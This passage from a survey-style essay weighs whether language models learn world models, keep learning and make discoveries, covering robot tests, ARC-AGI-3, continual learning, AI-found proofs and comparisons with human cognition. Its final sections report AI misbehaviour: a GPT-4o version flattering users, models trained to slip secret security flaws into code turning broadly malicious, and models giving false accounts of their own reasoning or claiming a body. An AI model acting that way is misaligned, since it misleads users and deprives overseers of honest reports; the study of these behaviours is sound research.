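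Ordinary LLMs can still make useful predictions over short periods. *World Models* (2026), a survey, describes WebDreamer, in which an LLM describes the likely result of each possible click on a web page before choosing one. WebDreamer did substantially better than agents that reacted without looking ahead, but its prediction errors build up over longer plans, as they do for V-JEPA 2.

### Driving a humanoid robot

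Physical tasks are a harder test of what a model has learned, because a model that can describe how to pour water may still fail to fill a cup. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which general-purpose models controlled a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. The models received images from a camera in the robot's head and acted by writing and running code.

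The robot had ten tasks: play a melody on a toy piano, checkmate in one move on a chessboard, add a number on an abacus, put a box on a shelf, load a dishwasher, load a washing machine, fit a part onto a cart, pour water through a coffee dripper, water plants, and walk to a goal. Each model practised each task five times and kept only the notes and code it had written. It then tried the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts.

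OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 came next with 43. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time with the piano, the abacus and the cart. Every model reached the goal in every walking test. But in 90 attempts between them, the models got only five dishes into the dishwasher and no laundry into the washing machine.

These results are hard to reconcile with the view that such models learn only what people say, because the models had to predict how an unfamiliar scene would change as the robot moved. The results don't show how much of this the models learned from text, because they were also trained on images. They also don't show that a language model can balance a body. Anthropic found that models mostly fail when they have to control a robot's joints directly, but can complete real tasks when they supervise a controller that can already move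 the robot.

Tests on real robots point the same way. In *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a G1 robot tidied a kitchen it had never been in and fetched medicine that was out of view. GPT-6 Astra decided what to do, using ready-made skills for walking, picking things up and opening drawers. *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (量子位, 2026) reports a test by the company XDOF in which GPT-6.2 Astra controlled a two-armed robot and succeeded in 41.2 per cent of attempts at 16 tasks. Two months earlier, GPT-6 Astra had managed 19.6 per cent. The newer model tied a knot in a rope and unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had done in 143 earlier attempts.

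The trouble with dishes and laundry is what we would expect if text teaches little about touch and exact movement. LeCun hopes to fill this kind of gap by learning from video. The progress on ropes and T-shirts suggests that the gap can narrow. Speed is another limit. *Robot-Use Agents* reports that LLMs pause for a long time between commands, so a model that correctly predicts a cup will fall may still be too slow to catch it.

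### What happens after a surprise

Patel told Sutton that an LLM, if asked, would predict how a user would respond. Sutton did not count this as a real prediction, because the model would not learn from being wrong. Patel pointed out that models working on a mathematics problem often notice that an approach is wrong and start again.

Robots give clearer examples because the correction comes from outside the model. In *HomeBody*, the LLM could revise its next decision when an action failed. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how GPT-6 Astra used a cheap robot arm to paint an impressive picture of the Golden Gate Bridge after five iterations. So the claim that LLMs never respond to surprise is wrong, at least when they work as agents.

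However, correcting a plan is different from correcting a world model. After a detour, the Manhattan model can usually work out where the taxi is, but it has no way to change its map. If a street closed permanently, it would keep sending taxis there. An LLM can account for the closure through in-context learning or a saved note, but Sutton wants a lasting correction, in which the surprise changes the weights.

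### Tests that would separate the two sides

A good test would use cases where what happens differs from what people say. Researchers could ask a model to predict the results of experiments that surprised the experts and were carried out after the model's training ended. A system that had learned only what people say would tend to make the experts' mistakes, while one with a better model of the world would be right more often than the experts. The test would need enough experiments to rule out luck.

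To isolate the effect of text, researchers could train one network on text alone and another on video alone, using the same amount of computation. Both networks, and a third with random initial weights, would then learn to use the same robot, with the same controller and amount of practice. Sutton would expect the text network to have little or no advantage over the random one. If it learned much faster than the random one, he would be wrong about that, even if the video network was better at loading dishes.

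Another test would put an agent in a simulated room where gravity pulls slightly sideways, and have it predict the result of each action before taking it. After the agent had watched a ball roll off course, researchers would ask it to predict how poured water would fall and how a rope would hang. An agent with a general model of gravity should change all these predictions at once, while one with only separate habits would have to learn each case individually. The researchers could put the agent back in the room the next day, with and without its notes, to see whether it had to learn about the gravity again.

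## Whether a trained language model can keep learning and discover new things

An agent that had to relearn the sideways gravity every morning could still be useful if it learned quickly and kept good notes. Sutton wants learning to make lasting changes to the weights, which runs into the two problems that have delayed Oak: forgetting old skills and losing the ability to learn new ones.

### Why new lessons erase old ones

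Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described the first problem, now known as catastrophic forgetting, in "Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks" (1989). They trained a small network to add 1 to other digits until it got every sum right, then started training it to add 2. After one round of this new training, it could no longer add 1 correctly.

A network can forget what it learned earlier even when it has the capacity to hold both the old and the new. For example, a tiny network might multiply each of its two inputs by a weight and add the results. With both weights at 1, it correctly gives 2 for the inputs (1, 1). If it is then trained only to give 3 for (1, 0), the first weight rises to 3 and the second stays at 1, because the second input is zero. The network now wrongly gives 4 for (1, 1). Weights of 3 and −1 would get both cases right, and training that alternated between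 the cases would find them.

Pretraining largely avoids forgetting because developers mix all the subjects together. A deployed assistant can't do this because it gets one user's problems in the order they arrive. Javed told Sequoia Capital that updating a whole model on one new example badly damages its earlier knowledge, and that Cursor uses large batches to get around this. With large batches, everyone gets the same update, but Javed wants to teach his own copy of a model something specific without competing with 100,000 other users.

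Sutton says forgetting is "totally curable". He would give each weight its own step size, as in his plans for Oak, and keep adding new units. The tiny network shows why he needs both. Separate step sizes alone wouldn't help, because only the first weight affects the new case. But if the network gained a unit that produced 1 when the second input was zero and 0 otherwise, it could learn the new case by giving that unit a weight of 2 and barely changing the first weight. Its answer for (1, 1) would stay at 2.

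Javed doubts that developers could apply these methods to a finished LLM. The network has to learn its step sizes along with its knowledge, so developers would have to train a new model from scratch.

### How a network stops learning

A network can also run short of useful new units. Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues demonstrated this in "Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning", which *Nature* published in 2024. They gave a network a long series of tasks. In each one it had to tell two categories of picture apart, such as cats and houses, or stop signs and school buses. For each pair, they trained the network on 1,200 pictures and tested it on 200 new ones. They never retested it on earlier pairs, so forgetting could not lower its score.

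The network got 89 per cent right on an early task, but only 77 per cent on the 2,000th. By then it did about as well as a linear network, which has no intermediate layers where detectors could develop. In another experiment, a larger network learned 100 categories, five at a time, with pictures of all the earlier categories still available. It ended up about five percentage points less accurate than a network trained from scratch on all 100.

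Random starting weights give a network a wide variety of units, some of which happen to respond to something useful. Long training uses up this variety, as some units stop responding to any picture and others come to do much the same job as their neighbours.

Dohare and colleagues restored the variety with continual backpropagation. Backpropagation is the standard method of working out how to adjust each weight. The new version also keeps a running score of how much each unit contributes:

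*u* = |*h*| × Σ|*w*|

Here *h* is the unit's output and the *w* are the weights on its connections to the next layer. A unit with a typical output of 0.5 and outgoing weights of 0.2 and −0.4 scores 0.5 × (0.2 + 0.4) = 0.3. The algorithm occasionally resets a unit with one of the lowest scores, giving it new random incoming weights and setting its outgoing weights to zero so that it doesn't disturb the network's answers. It then protects the unit from another reset for a while, so that the unit has time to become useful. In the experiment with 100 categories, a layer of 512 units had about one reset every 200 updates. On the paired pictures, this was enough to keep accuracy high for thousands of tasks.

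These were small networks learning unrelated tasks, so the result doesn't show how fast an LLM would lose its ability to learn. Continual backpropagation also doesn't prevent forgetting by itself. A unit that an agent needs only for its yearly tax return would have a low score by the autumn, and the algorithm might reset it.

### A test without instructions

LLM developers have mostly relied on in-context learning and written notes instead. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that designs tests of learning ability, made a good test of the limits of these methods. Its benchmark, described in the paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), consists of 135 short games, 110 of them private. Each game uses a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and allows at most seven kinds of action. Players get no instructions and must work out the goal themselves. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, so players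 can rely only on basic ideas, such as that objects persist and can bounce.

An agent scores well by finishing each level in few actions. If *h* is the human baseline for a level and *a* is the number of actions the agent took, then

level score = (*h* / *a*)²

with a cap for agents that need fewer actions than people. If the baseline is 10, an agent that takes 20 actions scores 25 per cent, and one that takes 100 scores 1 per cent. Later levels count for more. An agent that matched people on the first four levels of a five-level game and failed the last would score 10/15, or 67 per cent.

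The baseline comes from a controlled study of 458 people, described in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished. The baseline for a level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. So when the foundation says that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games, it means that at least two people finished each one, not that a typical person would finish them all. The pseudonymous forum commenter momom2 argues that this method guarantees high human scores and penalises anything below them. The criticism is fair, but it has mattered less since the models began to beat the baseline.

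When ARC-AGI-3 appeared in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 per cent soon afterwards, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. By November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed 100 per cent for GPT-6.2.

That score depends on how much the model can remember between moves. In the foundation's standard setup, a model keeps only the notes it writes. The foundation also tests models with their developers' own memory features, which keep a record of the model's reasoning from move to move and condense the record when it grows too long. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the December results for the standard setup.

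| Model | Reasoning kept between moves | Own notes only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% | 70.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% | 81.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 49.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | 62.7% |

Memory mattered more than thinking time for GPT-6 Astra on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. The model scored 96.7 per cent on its lowest reasoning setting when it could keep its reasoning, but 62.7 per cent on its highest setting when it could keep only notes, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI had already found in July that two memory settings tripled an earlier model's score (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026).

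On its highest setting and with its reasoning kept, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than AI. But a run of 55 games with the model cost about $19,000, or roughly $340 a game, while the foundation paid people about $13 for each game they tried, before bonuses.

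Smaller models can learn this way too. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent with 176 billion weights that ran on one graphics card and scored 75.56 per cent on a competition's public leaderboard. The agent tried a few actions at a time to test its guesses about the rules, then saved the rules it had confirmed, the guesses it had ruled out and any scripts it could reuse. Its weights were not trained on the test games.

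### What notes can and cannot hold

An agent can build and check a model of a game while its weights stay fixed, as GPT-6 Astra did in a maze game where it could write and run code. It began with a program for finding its way, then added rules for combat and later a model of how the guards patrolled. It also wrote a program to compare its predictions with what happened.

Saved programs also partly answer the objection that notes can hold facts but not skills, in the way that a person can't learn to ride a bicycle by reading notes. An agent that has written a good route-finding program can run it again later. This works for skills the agent can write as code, but it wouldn't help much with recognising a particular machine's worn bearing by its sound, which people learn by hearing many bearings and can hardly put into words.

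High scores on ARC-AGI-3 are weak evidence that an agent can learn over months. The games are short and follow fixed rules, and the designers deliberately made them different from one another. They rejected a pair of games if one program could solve both and was less than half the length of two separate programs. An agent would therefore gain almost nothing by carrying knowledge from one game to the next.

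Some models may also have been trained on similar games. The foundation's paper gives evidence of this for its earlier puzzles, where Google's Gemini 3 used the standard colour for each number without being given the code. Private games make such training less useful, but they can't rule it out.

### Models that change their weights during use

Several research groups have built models that learn by updating their weights as they work. The simplest method is test-time training, in which a model trains on a puzzle's examples before it answers. NVIDIA's team used it with a 4-billion-weight model to win the 2025 ARC competition. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) gives the winning score as 24 per cent, at a cost of 20 cents a puzzle. The weight changes helped with the current puzzle, and the model didn't need them afterwards.

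"Self-Adapting Language Models" (2025), by Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues, describes a method meant to give a language model lasting knowledge. The model reads a passage, writes out what follows from it, and trains on what it wrote. It then has to answer questions without seeing the passage. Reinforcement learning taught it to write the kind of study material that most improved its answers. But when it studied one passage after another, it gradually forgot the earlier ones.

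Arnuv Tandon and colleagues applied the same idea to long documents in "End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context" (2025). An ordinary LLM uses all the earlier text to predict each new token. Their model directly uses only the most recent text, and adjusts some of its weights as it reads so that they store a compressed version of the rest. It predicted text as well as an ordinary model of the same size, but was much worse at recalling one exact detail from a long document.

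In "Learning to Discover at Test Time" (2026), Mert Yuksekgonul and colleagues trained a model with reinforcement learning while it worked on a single hard problem. A researcher needs only one solution, so their training favoured the single best one instead of rewarding good results on average across many problems, as ordinary training does.

| Method | Weights in the model | Result |
|---|---|---|
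| Training on a puzzle's examples | 4 billion | 24% on ARC-AGI-2 |
| Training on self-written study material | 7 billion | Correct answers without the passage rose from 33% to 47% |
| Training on a document while reading it | 3 billion | 2.7 times as fast as an ordinary model on 128,000 tokens |
| Reinforcement learning on one problem | 120 billion | An improved bound on a problem posed by Paul Erdős, and graphics-chip code up to twice as fast as the previous best |

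These methods show that changing a model's weights during use is possible and sometimes very useful, even in a fairly large model. None of the experiments shows a model learning from one long stream of work while keeping what it learned earlier. When the weight changes were meant to last, forgetting was again a problem.

A long series of games would be a good test of whether agents need lasting changes to their weights. The games would look different but reuse the same mechanics, unlike those in ARC-AGI-3, so that experience with earlier games helped in later ones. Three copies of an agent would play 500 games. One would update its weights, another would keep notes and programs, and the third would start afresh each time. If the copy with notes learned the 500th game as fast as the one that updated its weights, continual learning in Sutton's sense would have little practical advantage, at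 least for work of this kind. Researchers could then give all three a game with new mechanics. If the copy that had kept updating its weights learned it more slowly than the one that started afresh, it would be losing its ability to learn.

### Judging one's own ideas

Even an agent that never forgot anything might learn only what people already know. In June 2026 Sutton argued that generative AI is good at imitation but can't evaluate its own output, so it can't make real discoveries. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents* summarises the argument and says he wants agents that handle variation, evaluation and selection themselves, which means producing many ideas, finding out which are good, and building on those.

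Earlier research gives him some support. In "Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet" (2023), Jie Huang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to review its own answers to school mathematics problems, without telling it which were wrong. Its accuracy fell from 95.5 to 89 per cent after two rounds, because it changed more right answers to wrong ones than the reverse.

But a model can also practise judging. DeepSeek trained one model to grade written proofs, then used its grades to train another to write proofs and assess them honestly. The company's "DeepSeekMath-V2" (2025) reports that the resulting model solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. So a language model can sometimes evaluate its own work, although its judgement can still be wrong.

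A separate program can also do the judging. DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, from 2025, uses LLMs to suggest changes to a piece of code, runs each new version, and keeps the best as starting points for more changes. It found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, while the previous method, from 1969, needed 49. The LLMs supplied the variation, and ordinary software measured the results and chose between them, so only the system as a whole did everything on Sutton's list.

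### The proofs of late 2026

In the autumn of 2026, AI systems solved much harder problems. On October 26, OpenAI released a proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions, which solves half of a Millennium Prize problem. The theory describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, and physicists had used it for decades without such a proof. Douglas, Gross et al. (November 2026) reported in "Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory" that a committee of five outside experts accepted the proof but said it did not properly credit the earlier human work it rested on.

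In early November, the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, using a system that ran an unreleased Anthropic model. The theorem means that, on most random inputs, a quantum computer can't answer a yes-or-no question with exponentially fewer readings of the data than an ordinary computer needs. The system found the proof on the third day of a run. Scott Aaronson (November 2026) reports in "Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!" that human experts have read and understood it.

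In six papers dated December 4, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. "OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere" (GeekRadar, December 2026) reports that the model constructed "exotic" spheres, which match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. Faisal also mentions a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude.

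These results were not on the internet, so nobody could have copied them from there. They are discoveries by any ordinary standard, and Sutton's argument must therefore be wrong about systems of this kind. That leaves the question of where the judgement came from.

Part of it came from proof checkers. All three of the results from OpenAI and Physical Superintelligence have computer-checked proofs, and at least the last two used a checker called Lean. A proof for Lean has to spell out every step in a formal language. To prove that two even numbers have an even sum, for example, a model could write the numbers as 2*m* and 2*n* and then state that

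2*m* + 2*n* = 2(*m* + *n*)

Lean accepts this because it follows from the rules of arithmetic. If the model had written 2*mn* on the right, Lean would have rejected the step, and the model could have tried something else. The model can make thousands of mistakes as long as it eventually produces a correct proof. Lean's checking removes much of the danger in trusting a system that writes plausible text.

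However, a checker can confirm that a step is correct but not that it is useful. A mathematician might prove a hundred true statements about four-dimensional spheres without getting any closer to settling the conjecture. In a search that lasts days, an AI system has to decide which unfinished ideas deserve more work long before there is a complete proof to check, so it needs something like AlphaZero's estimate of who is winning. An LLM learns to judge what is promising partly from reading human mathematics and partly from practice on problems with checkable answers. So although Lean checked whether the final proof was valid, some of the judgement that led to it must have come from the AI.

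A checker also can't verify that a formal statement means what mathematicians intended, which is one reason for experts to read the proofs. And people had chosen the questions, which were already famous conjectures, so settling them doesn't show that a system could have thought of them.

### From mathematics to the laboratory

Sutton had answered this kind of result in advance, telling Patel that mathematics is computational and resembles ordinary planning, whereas the consequences of actions in the physical world have to be learned. Lean determines how each step changes the state of a proof, but chemists have no such program to determine what a new mixture will do.

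Lean can check a short proof step almost immediately, while an experiment may take weeks and give a misleading result. But an experiment can still serve the same purpose as a proof checker, because both test an idea by something other than how plausible it sounds.

OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks tried this with cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins in a mixture of cell parts instead of in living cells. GPT-5 designed batches of recipes, and an automated laboratory mixed them, measured how much protein they made, and returned the data for the next batch. The companies reported in February 2026 that after they had tested more than 36,000 recipes, the cost of making a standard test protein was 40 per cent below the previous best. GPT-5 could not have learned from existing text which recipe would work best, so it had to learn from the results.

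An earlier project left more of the thinking to the AI. "Robin" (2025), from the nonprofit FutureHouse, describes a group of LLM agents that looked for a treatment for dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. The agents read the literature, proposed helping certain eye cells clear away debris, and suggested drugs to test. People did the laboratory work, and the agents analysed the data and identified ripasudil, an existing glaucoma drug that improved debris clearance in the cells. The drug had not been tried on patients for this purpose.

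Both results are evidence against the view that LLM-based systems can discover things only where the rules are known, but they are more modest than the proofs. One improved a recipe, using a measure of success that people had chosen, and the other found a possible new use for a known drug. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of LLMs, calls the model's symbolic world models impressive but likewise predicts that it will do best where answers can be verified and have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world.

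Demis Hassabis has suggested a stricter test: train a model only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. Success would be strong evidence that a language model can discover new things, but failure would be less conclusive, because far less text survives from before 1911 than today's models train on. The ARC Prize Foundation plans a more practical test, ARC-AGI-4, for early 2027. Faisal reports that its tasks will require new ideas rather than the application of known ones.

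The most direct test of Sutton's position would be in the laboratory. Researchers could give an AI system and a team of scientists the same budget in a field such as materials chemistry, and let each choose its own questions. Both would record their predictions before running any experiments, and a separate laboratory would repeat the most surprising results. Experts who didn't know which side had produced a finding would judge whether it mattered. If the system's findings held up and changed what other chemists worked on, Sutton could no longer defend his argument by distinguishing mathematics from the empirical world. If the system found only better recipes while the scientists found new principles, he would have identified a real limit. The researchers should also run the system with and without updates to its weights, because a model might need Sutton's kind of learning to make discoveries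 even if it doesn't need it for everyday work.

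## How far language models resemble people

An AI system could make discoveries as good as a chemist's by methods no chemist would use. LLMs are more likely than other machines to resemble people, because most of what they know comes from human writing. But writing records what people said and did much more fully than what went on in their heads or why they acted, so LLMs may resemble people more in behaviour than in inner workings or motives.

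### Predicting people's choices

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, tried to build one model that could predict what people do in any psychology experiment that words can describe. They collected 10.7 million choices that about 60,000 people had made in 160 experiments, and turned each person's session into text. In a typical passage, the participant sees a big white square and presses R, which is correct. To make their model, Centaur, they trained Llama 3.1, an LLM with 70 billion weights, to predict which key each person would press next. They left the original weights unchanged and trained only added ones, equal to 0.15 per cent of the total.

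The team trained Centaur on data from 90 per cent of the participants and tested it on the other 10 per cent. They also tested it on experiments that were not in the training data. One changed the story of a game in the training data from spaceships to magic carpets. Another gave people three options to gamble on, instead of the two in a similar training game. A third used logic questions from a law school admission test, although the training data contained no experiments on logical reasoning. The table shows the typical probability that each model gave to the choice a person made, calculated from the model's average loss.

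| Test | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Psychologists' own model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| Familiar game, new story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Three options instead of two | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logic questions | 19% | 15% | None available |

Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the familiar experiments. Part of its lead may come from an uneven comparison, because each specialised model used the same settings for everyone, while Centaur could read a person's earlier choices and adapt to that person's habits.

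Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, suspected that Centaur was using shortcuts. For example, someone who has pressed the same key five times may well press it again, and a model can learn this without understanding the experiment. Liu and Ding took the four experiments on which Centaur had done best and either removed the instructions or replaced them with an order to always answer J. Centaur still beat the psychologists' models on all four. When they removed everything except the list of past choices, Centaur still beat those models on two.

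The order to answer J is a doubtful test of Centaur because the text went on to show the participant pressing other keys. A good predictor of people would conclude that this participant was ignoring the order. Centaur also did best with the original text in every comparison. An outside expert quoted in Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* thought the critics had shifted the burden of proof without refuting the general approach.

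Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, ran a more thorough test on smaller models that they had trained in the same way. Across 27 experiments, they removed information and measured how much of a model's advantage over guessing remained. Without instructions, 84 per cent remained. When they also hid what participants had seen and been told, such as by replacing "a big black triangle" with "a shape", the models did worse than guessing. The models did even worse when given only past choices. So these models largely don't need instructions, as Liu and Ding had found, but in most experiments they rely on the same information the participants had.

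Size made little difference in familiar experiments, where a model with 0.6 billion weights could match one with 70 billion. In 18 new experiments, however, only three of the fourteen small models beat the best LLM not trained on human choices. The small models had learned much more about how people behave in particular experiments than about how people behave in general.

Predicting a person's next choice is also easier than behaving like a person throughout a task, because the model sees the person's real earlier choices, so its own mistakes don't carry forward. When Binz and colleagues let Centaur play one gambling game by itself, it scored 54.1 points on average, compared with 52.8 for people. However, people in that game try more options when they have several choices left, then settle on the best, and *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) found no such change in Centaur. In a card-sorting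 test, Centaur also kept following an old rule much more often than people did after the rule had changed.

*Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls Centaur a step towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition. Oh and Gobet largely accept that this description also fits their own models, which cannot explain how a person makes a choice. They recommend using such models to estimate how predictable people are, so that psychologists can see how much their theories still miss.

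### Odd mistakes and a great deal of reading

LLMs make some mistakes that a person with similar abilities would not. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives examples from models that were otherwise good at mathematics. Some said that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, or could not count the Rs in "strawberry". When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 concluded in its reasoning that this was true, answered that it was false, and then apologised and said it was true.

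LLMs also need far more language than children do. The organisers of BabyLM, a yearly competition to train language models on a realistic amount of text, estimate that a child hears between 2 and 7 million words a year, which comes to at most 84 million by the age of twelve. Patel puts the training data for Llama 3 at about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words. That is about 130,000 times as many words as a twelve-year-old has heard, even using the upper estimate.

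The BabyLM competition limits its main entries to 100 million words of training text, roughly what a child might hear. GPT-BERT, which won in 2024, picked the grammatical sentence from pairs such as "The keys are on the table" and "The keys is on the table" about 86 per cent of the time. On questions that required basic knowledge of objects, space and people, it got about 58 per cent right, when guessing would have given 50. That much text seems to be enough for a network to learn most grammar, but not to learn much about the world.

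Even the success with grammar took a lot of repetition. "Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge" (2024) reports that entries using more computation generally did better, and many went through the same text repeatedly. The 2025 competition therefore allowed only ten passes through the text. Its best entries mostly changed the network's design or what it had to predict.

Children also learn about the world by looking and touching. In "Grounded Language Acquisition through the Eyes and Ears of a Single Child" (2024), Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a network on 61 hours of video from a camera on one child's head, together with what people said nearby. The network matched a word to the right picture out of four about 62 per cent of the time. That shows how pictures can help with a first vocabulary, but none of the 2024 BabyLM entries that used images beat the organisers' own models. Children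 also start with whatever evolution gave them, for which pretraining may be a partial substitute, so the gap in the number of words they learn from exaggerates the difference in how well children and language models learn.

### Comparing networks with brains

To compare an LLM with a brain, researchers give both the same sentences. A scanner measures the activity in each region of the brain, while the network produces thousands of numbers for each word. The researchers then look for a weighted sum of the network's numbers that predicts the activity of a region:

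predicted activity = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + *w*₃*a*₃ + …

Here the *a*s are the network's numbers and the *w*s are weights that the researchers fit on some of the scans. They then test the formula on the remaining scans and report how closely its predictions follow the real activity.

In "The Neural Architecture of Language" (2021), Martin Schrimpf and colleagues compared 43 language models with brain recordings. The models that were better at predicting the next word also tended to be better at predicting brain activity. On some datasets, the best model predicted nearly all the activity that could be predicted given the noise in the recordings. This fits the theory that the human brain also understands language partly by predicting what comes next.

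Binz and colleagues found that training a network on human choices, without any brain data, could make its activity better at predicting human brain activity. Centaur's activity predicted brain scans of 94 people playing versions of the spaceship game with other stories better than Llama's did. In scans of five people who had each read 1,000 short sentences, the improvement was barely detectable.

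An LLM's success at predicting brain activity can have a simple explanation. Ebrahim Feghhi and colleagues (2024) re-examined some widely reported results in "What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?" Brain activity changes slowly, so two scans taken a few seconds apart look similar whatever the person is reading. When researchers had fitted their formula to some scans and tested it on neighbouring ones, a signal that recorded only closeness in time predicted the activity better than an LLM did. In one dataset, sentence length and word position accounted for everything that an untrained network had seemed to explain.

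Better-designed comparisons still find some similarity between brains and LLMs, mostly in the information they represent. Someone could use a clock to predict how bright a garden will be, although a clock works nothing like the sun. Similarly, a brain and an LLM may both register that a sentence is about food without using the same steps.

The similarity also seems to be mainly limited to language. Eghbal Hosseini and colleagues (2024) found that a network trained on 100 million words predicted brain responses to sentences almost as well as one trained on far more. In "From Language to Cognition" (2025), Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues tracked models through training and found that their match with the brain's language regions rose along with their grammatical ability, then levelled off while their knowledge and reasoning kept improving. Most of the difference between a modern LLM and a BabyLM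 entry therefore has little to do with greater similarity to those regions.

### How a model adds 36 and 59

Researchers can learn more about a network's methods by tracing a single calculation. "On the Biology of a Large Language Model" (2025), by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 without writing out any steps.

Researchers found that a language model adding two numbers did two calculations at once. One estimated the size of the answer by combining a number near 36 with a number near 60 to get about 92. The other dealt only with the final digits, like a table entry recording that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5.

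Only the two results together determine the answer. If the estimate means that the sum lies between 88 and 97, the answer must be 95, the only number in that range that ends in 5. The same table entry for 6 and 9 was also active in texts without a written sum, such as those where the model had to work out the year a numbered journal volume appeared.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it said it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens, which is the method children learn at school. It had presumably learned this explanation from people's accounts of addition, but it had to find its own way of adding during training, which did not require the two to match.

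This makes the model unlike a person adding with a pencil, who really does carry the 1, but it is closer to people in general. In "Telling More Than We Can Know" (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None gave its position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered. People also estimate sums, and brain scans suggest that they use partly different regions for estimates and exact answers.

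An LLM that gives a false explanation of its thinking is not necessarily alien, but its explanations are poor evidence of how it thinks. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so a sum that is easy to trace may not be typical.

### Survival, imitation and approval

Karpathy expects LLMs to differ from animals most deeply in their motives, because different pressures shaped the two. Failing at any one of many tasks could kill an animal, which pushed animals towards all-round competence. An LLM faces no such threat when it miscounts the letters in "strawberry", so its abilities can remain much more uneven.

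Karpathy describes three pressures that shape LLMs in a process he calls commercial evolution. Most of their training rewards imitation, which makes them "shape shifters" that can continue any kind of text. Reinforcement learning then rewards completed tasks, which inclines a model to guess what each task is testing. Finally, companies compare versions of a model to see which one brings users back, and this favours versions that seek approval by flattering people.

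An episode in April 2025 supports the claim about approval. OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that praised users' bad ideas and agreed with their doubts and anger, then withdrew it within days. The company later said that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had probably weakened the signal that held flattery in check. People usually flatter each other because they want something from a particular person, whereas the model's flattery came from the average of many ratings.

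Karpathy infers the urges on his list from how models are trained, and he gives no measurements of them. Selecting for an outcome also may not produce a desire for that outcome. Evolution favoured animals that had many descendants, but animals want food, sex and safety, and few of them can want descendants as such.

### A character learned from text

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic think that imitation makes models more humanlike than Karpathy suggests. To continue a story about two colleagues who want the same job, a model has to keep track of what each of them knows and wants. Pretraining therefore teaches it to simulate a huge number of characters. Later training selects and refines one of them, a helpful assistant. On this account, which they call persona selection, people who talk to Claude are talking to something like a character in a novel, and the LLM is more like the author.

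The best evidence that language models resemble people comes from training that has unexpectedly broad effects. When researchers trained models to slip security flaws into code that users had asked for, the models also began to say in unrelated conversations that they wanted to harm people. The two behaviors have little in common as skills, but a person who secretly sabotages a customer's software is more likely to be malicious. When users in the training examples asked for flawed code, perhaps for a lesson on security, the wider malice did not appear. The code was much the same in both cases, but it suggested a bad character only when the flaws were secret.

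Researchers have also found signs of this inside a version of GPT-4o that had become malicious. One pattern of activity controlled its malice more strongly than any other, and the same pattern was active when the model processed quotations from morally dubious characters. The training seems to have strengthened something the model had already learned from books and websites.

Language models sometimes talk as if they were human. Claude has explained the craving for sugar by referring to "our ancestors" and "our bodies". Another Claude model, running a vending machine business, told a customer that it would deliver an order in person and was wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Developers probably had no reason to reward such claims in training, but a model could have picked them up from text written by people.

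Marks and colleagues explain the odd arithmetic by pointing out that an author's ignorance limits the characters. A novelist who believed that water boils at 50°C might write a brilliant chemist who says so. This explanation is reasonable, but it makes their account harder to refute, because almost any unhumanlike behaviour could be put down to the model portraying a character badly.

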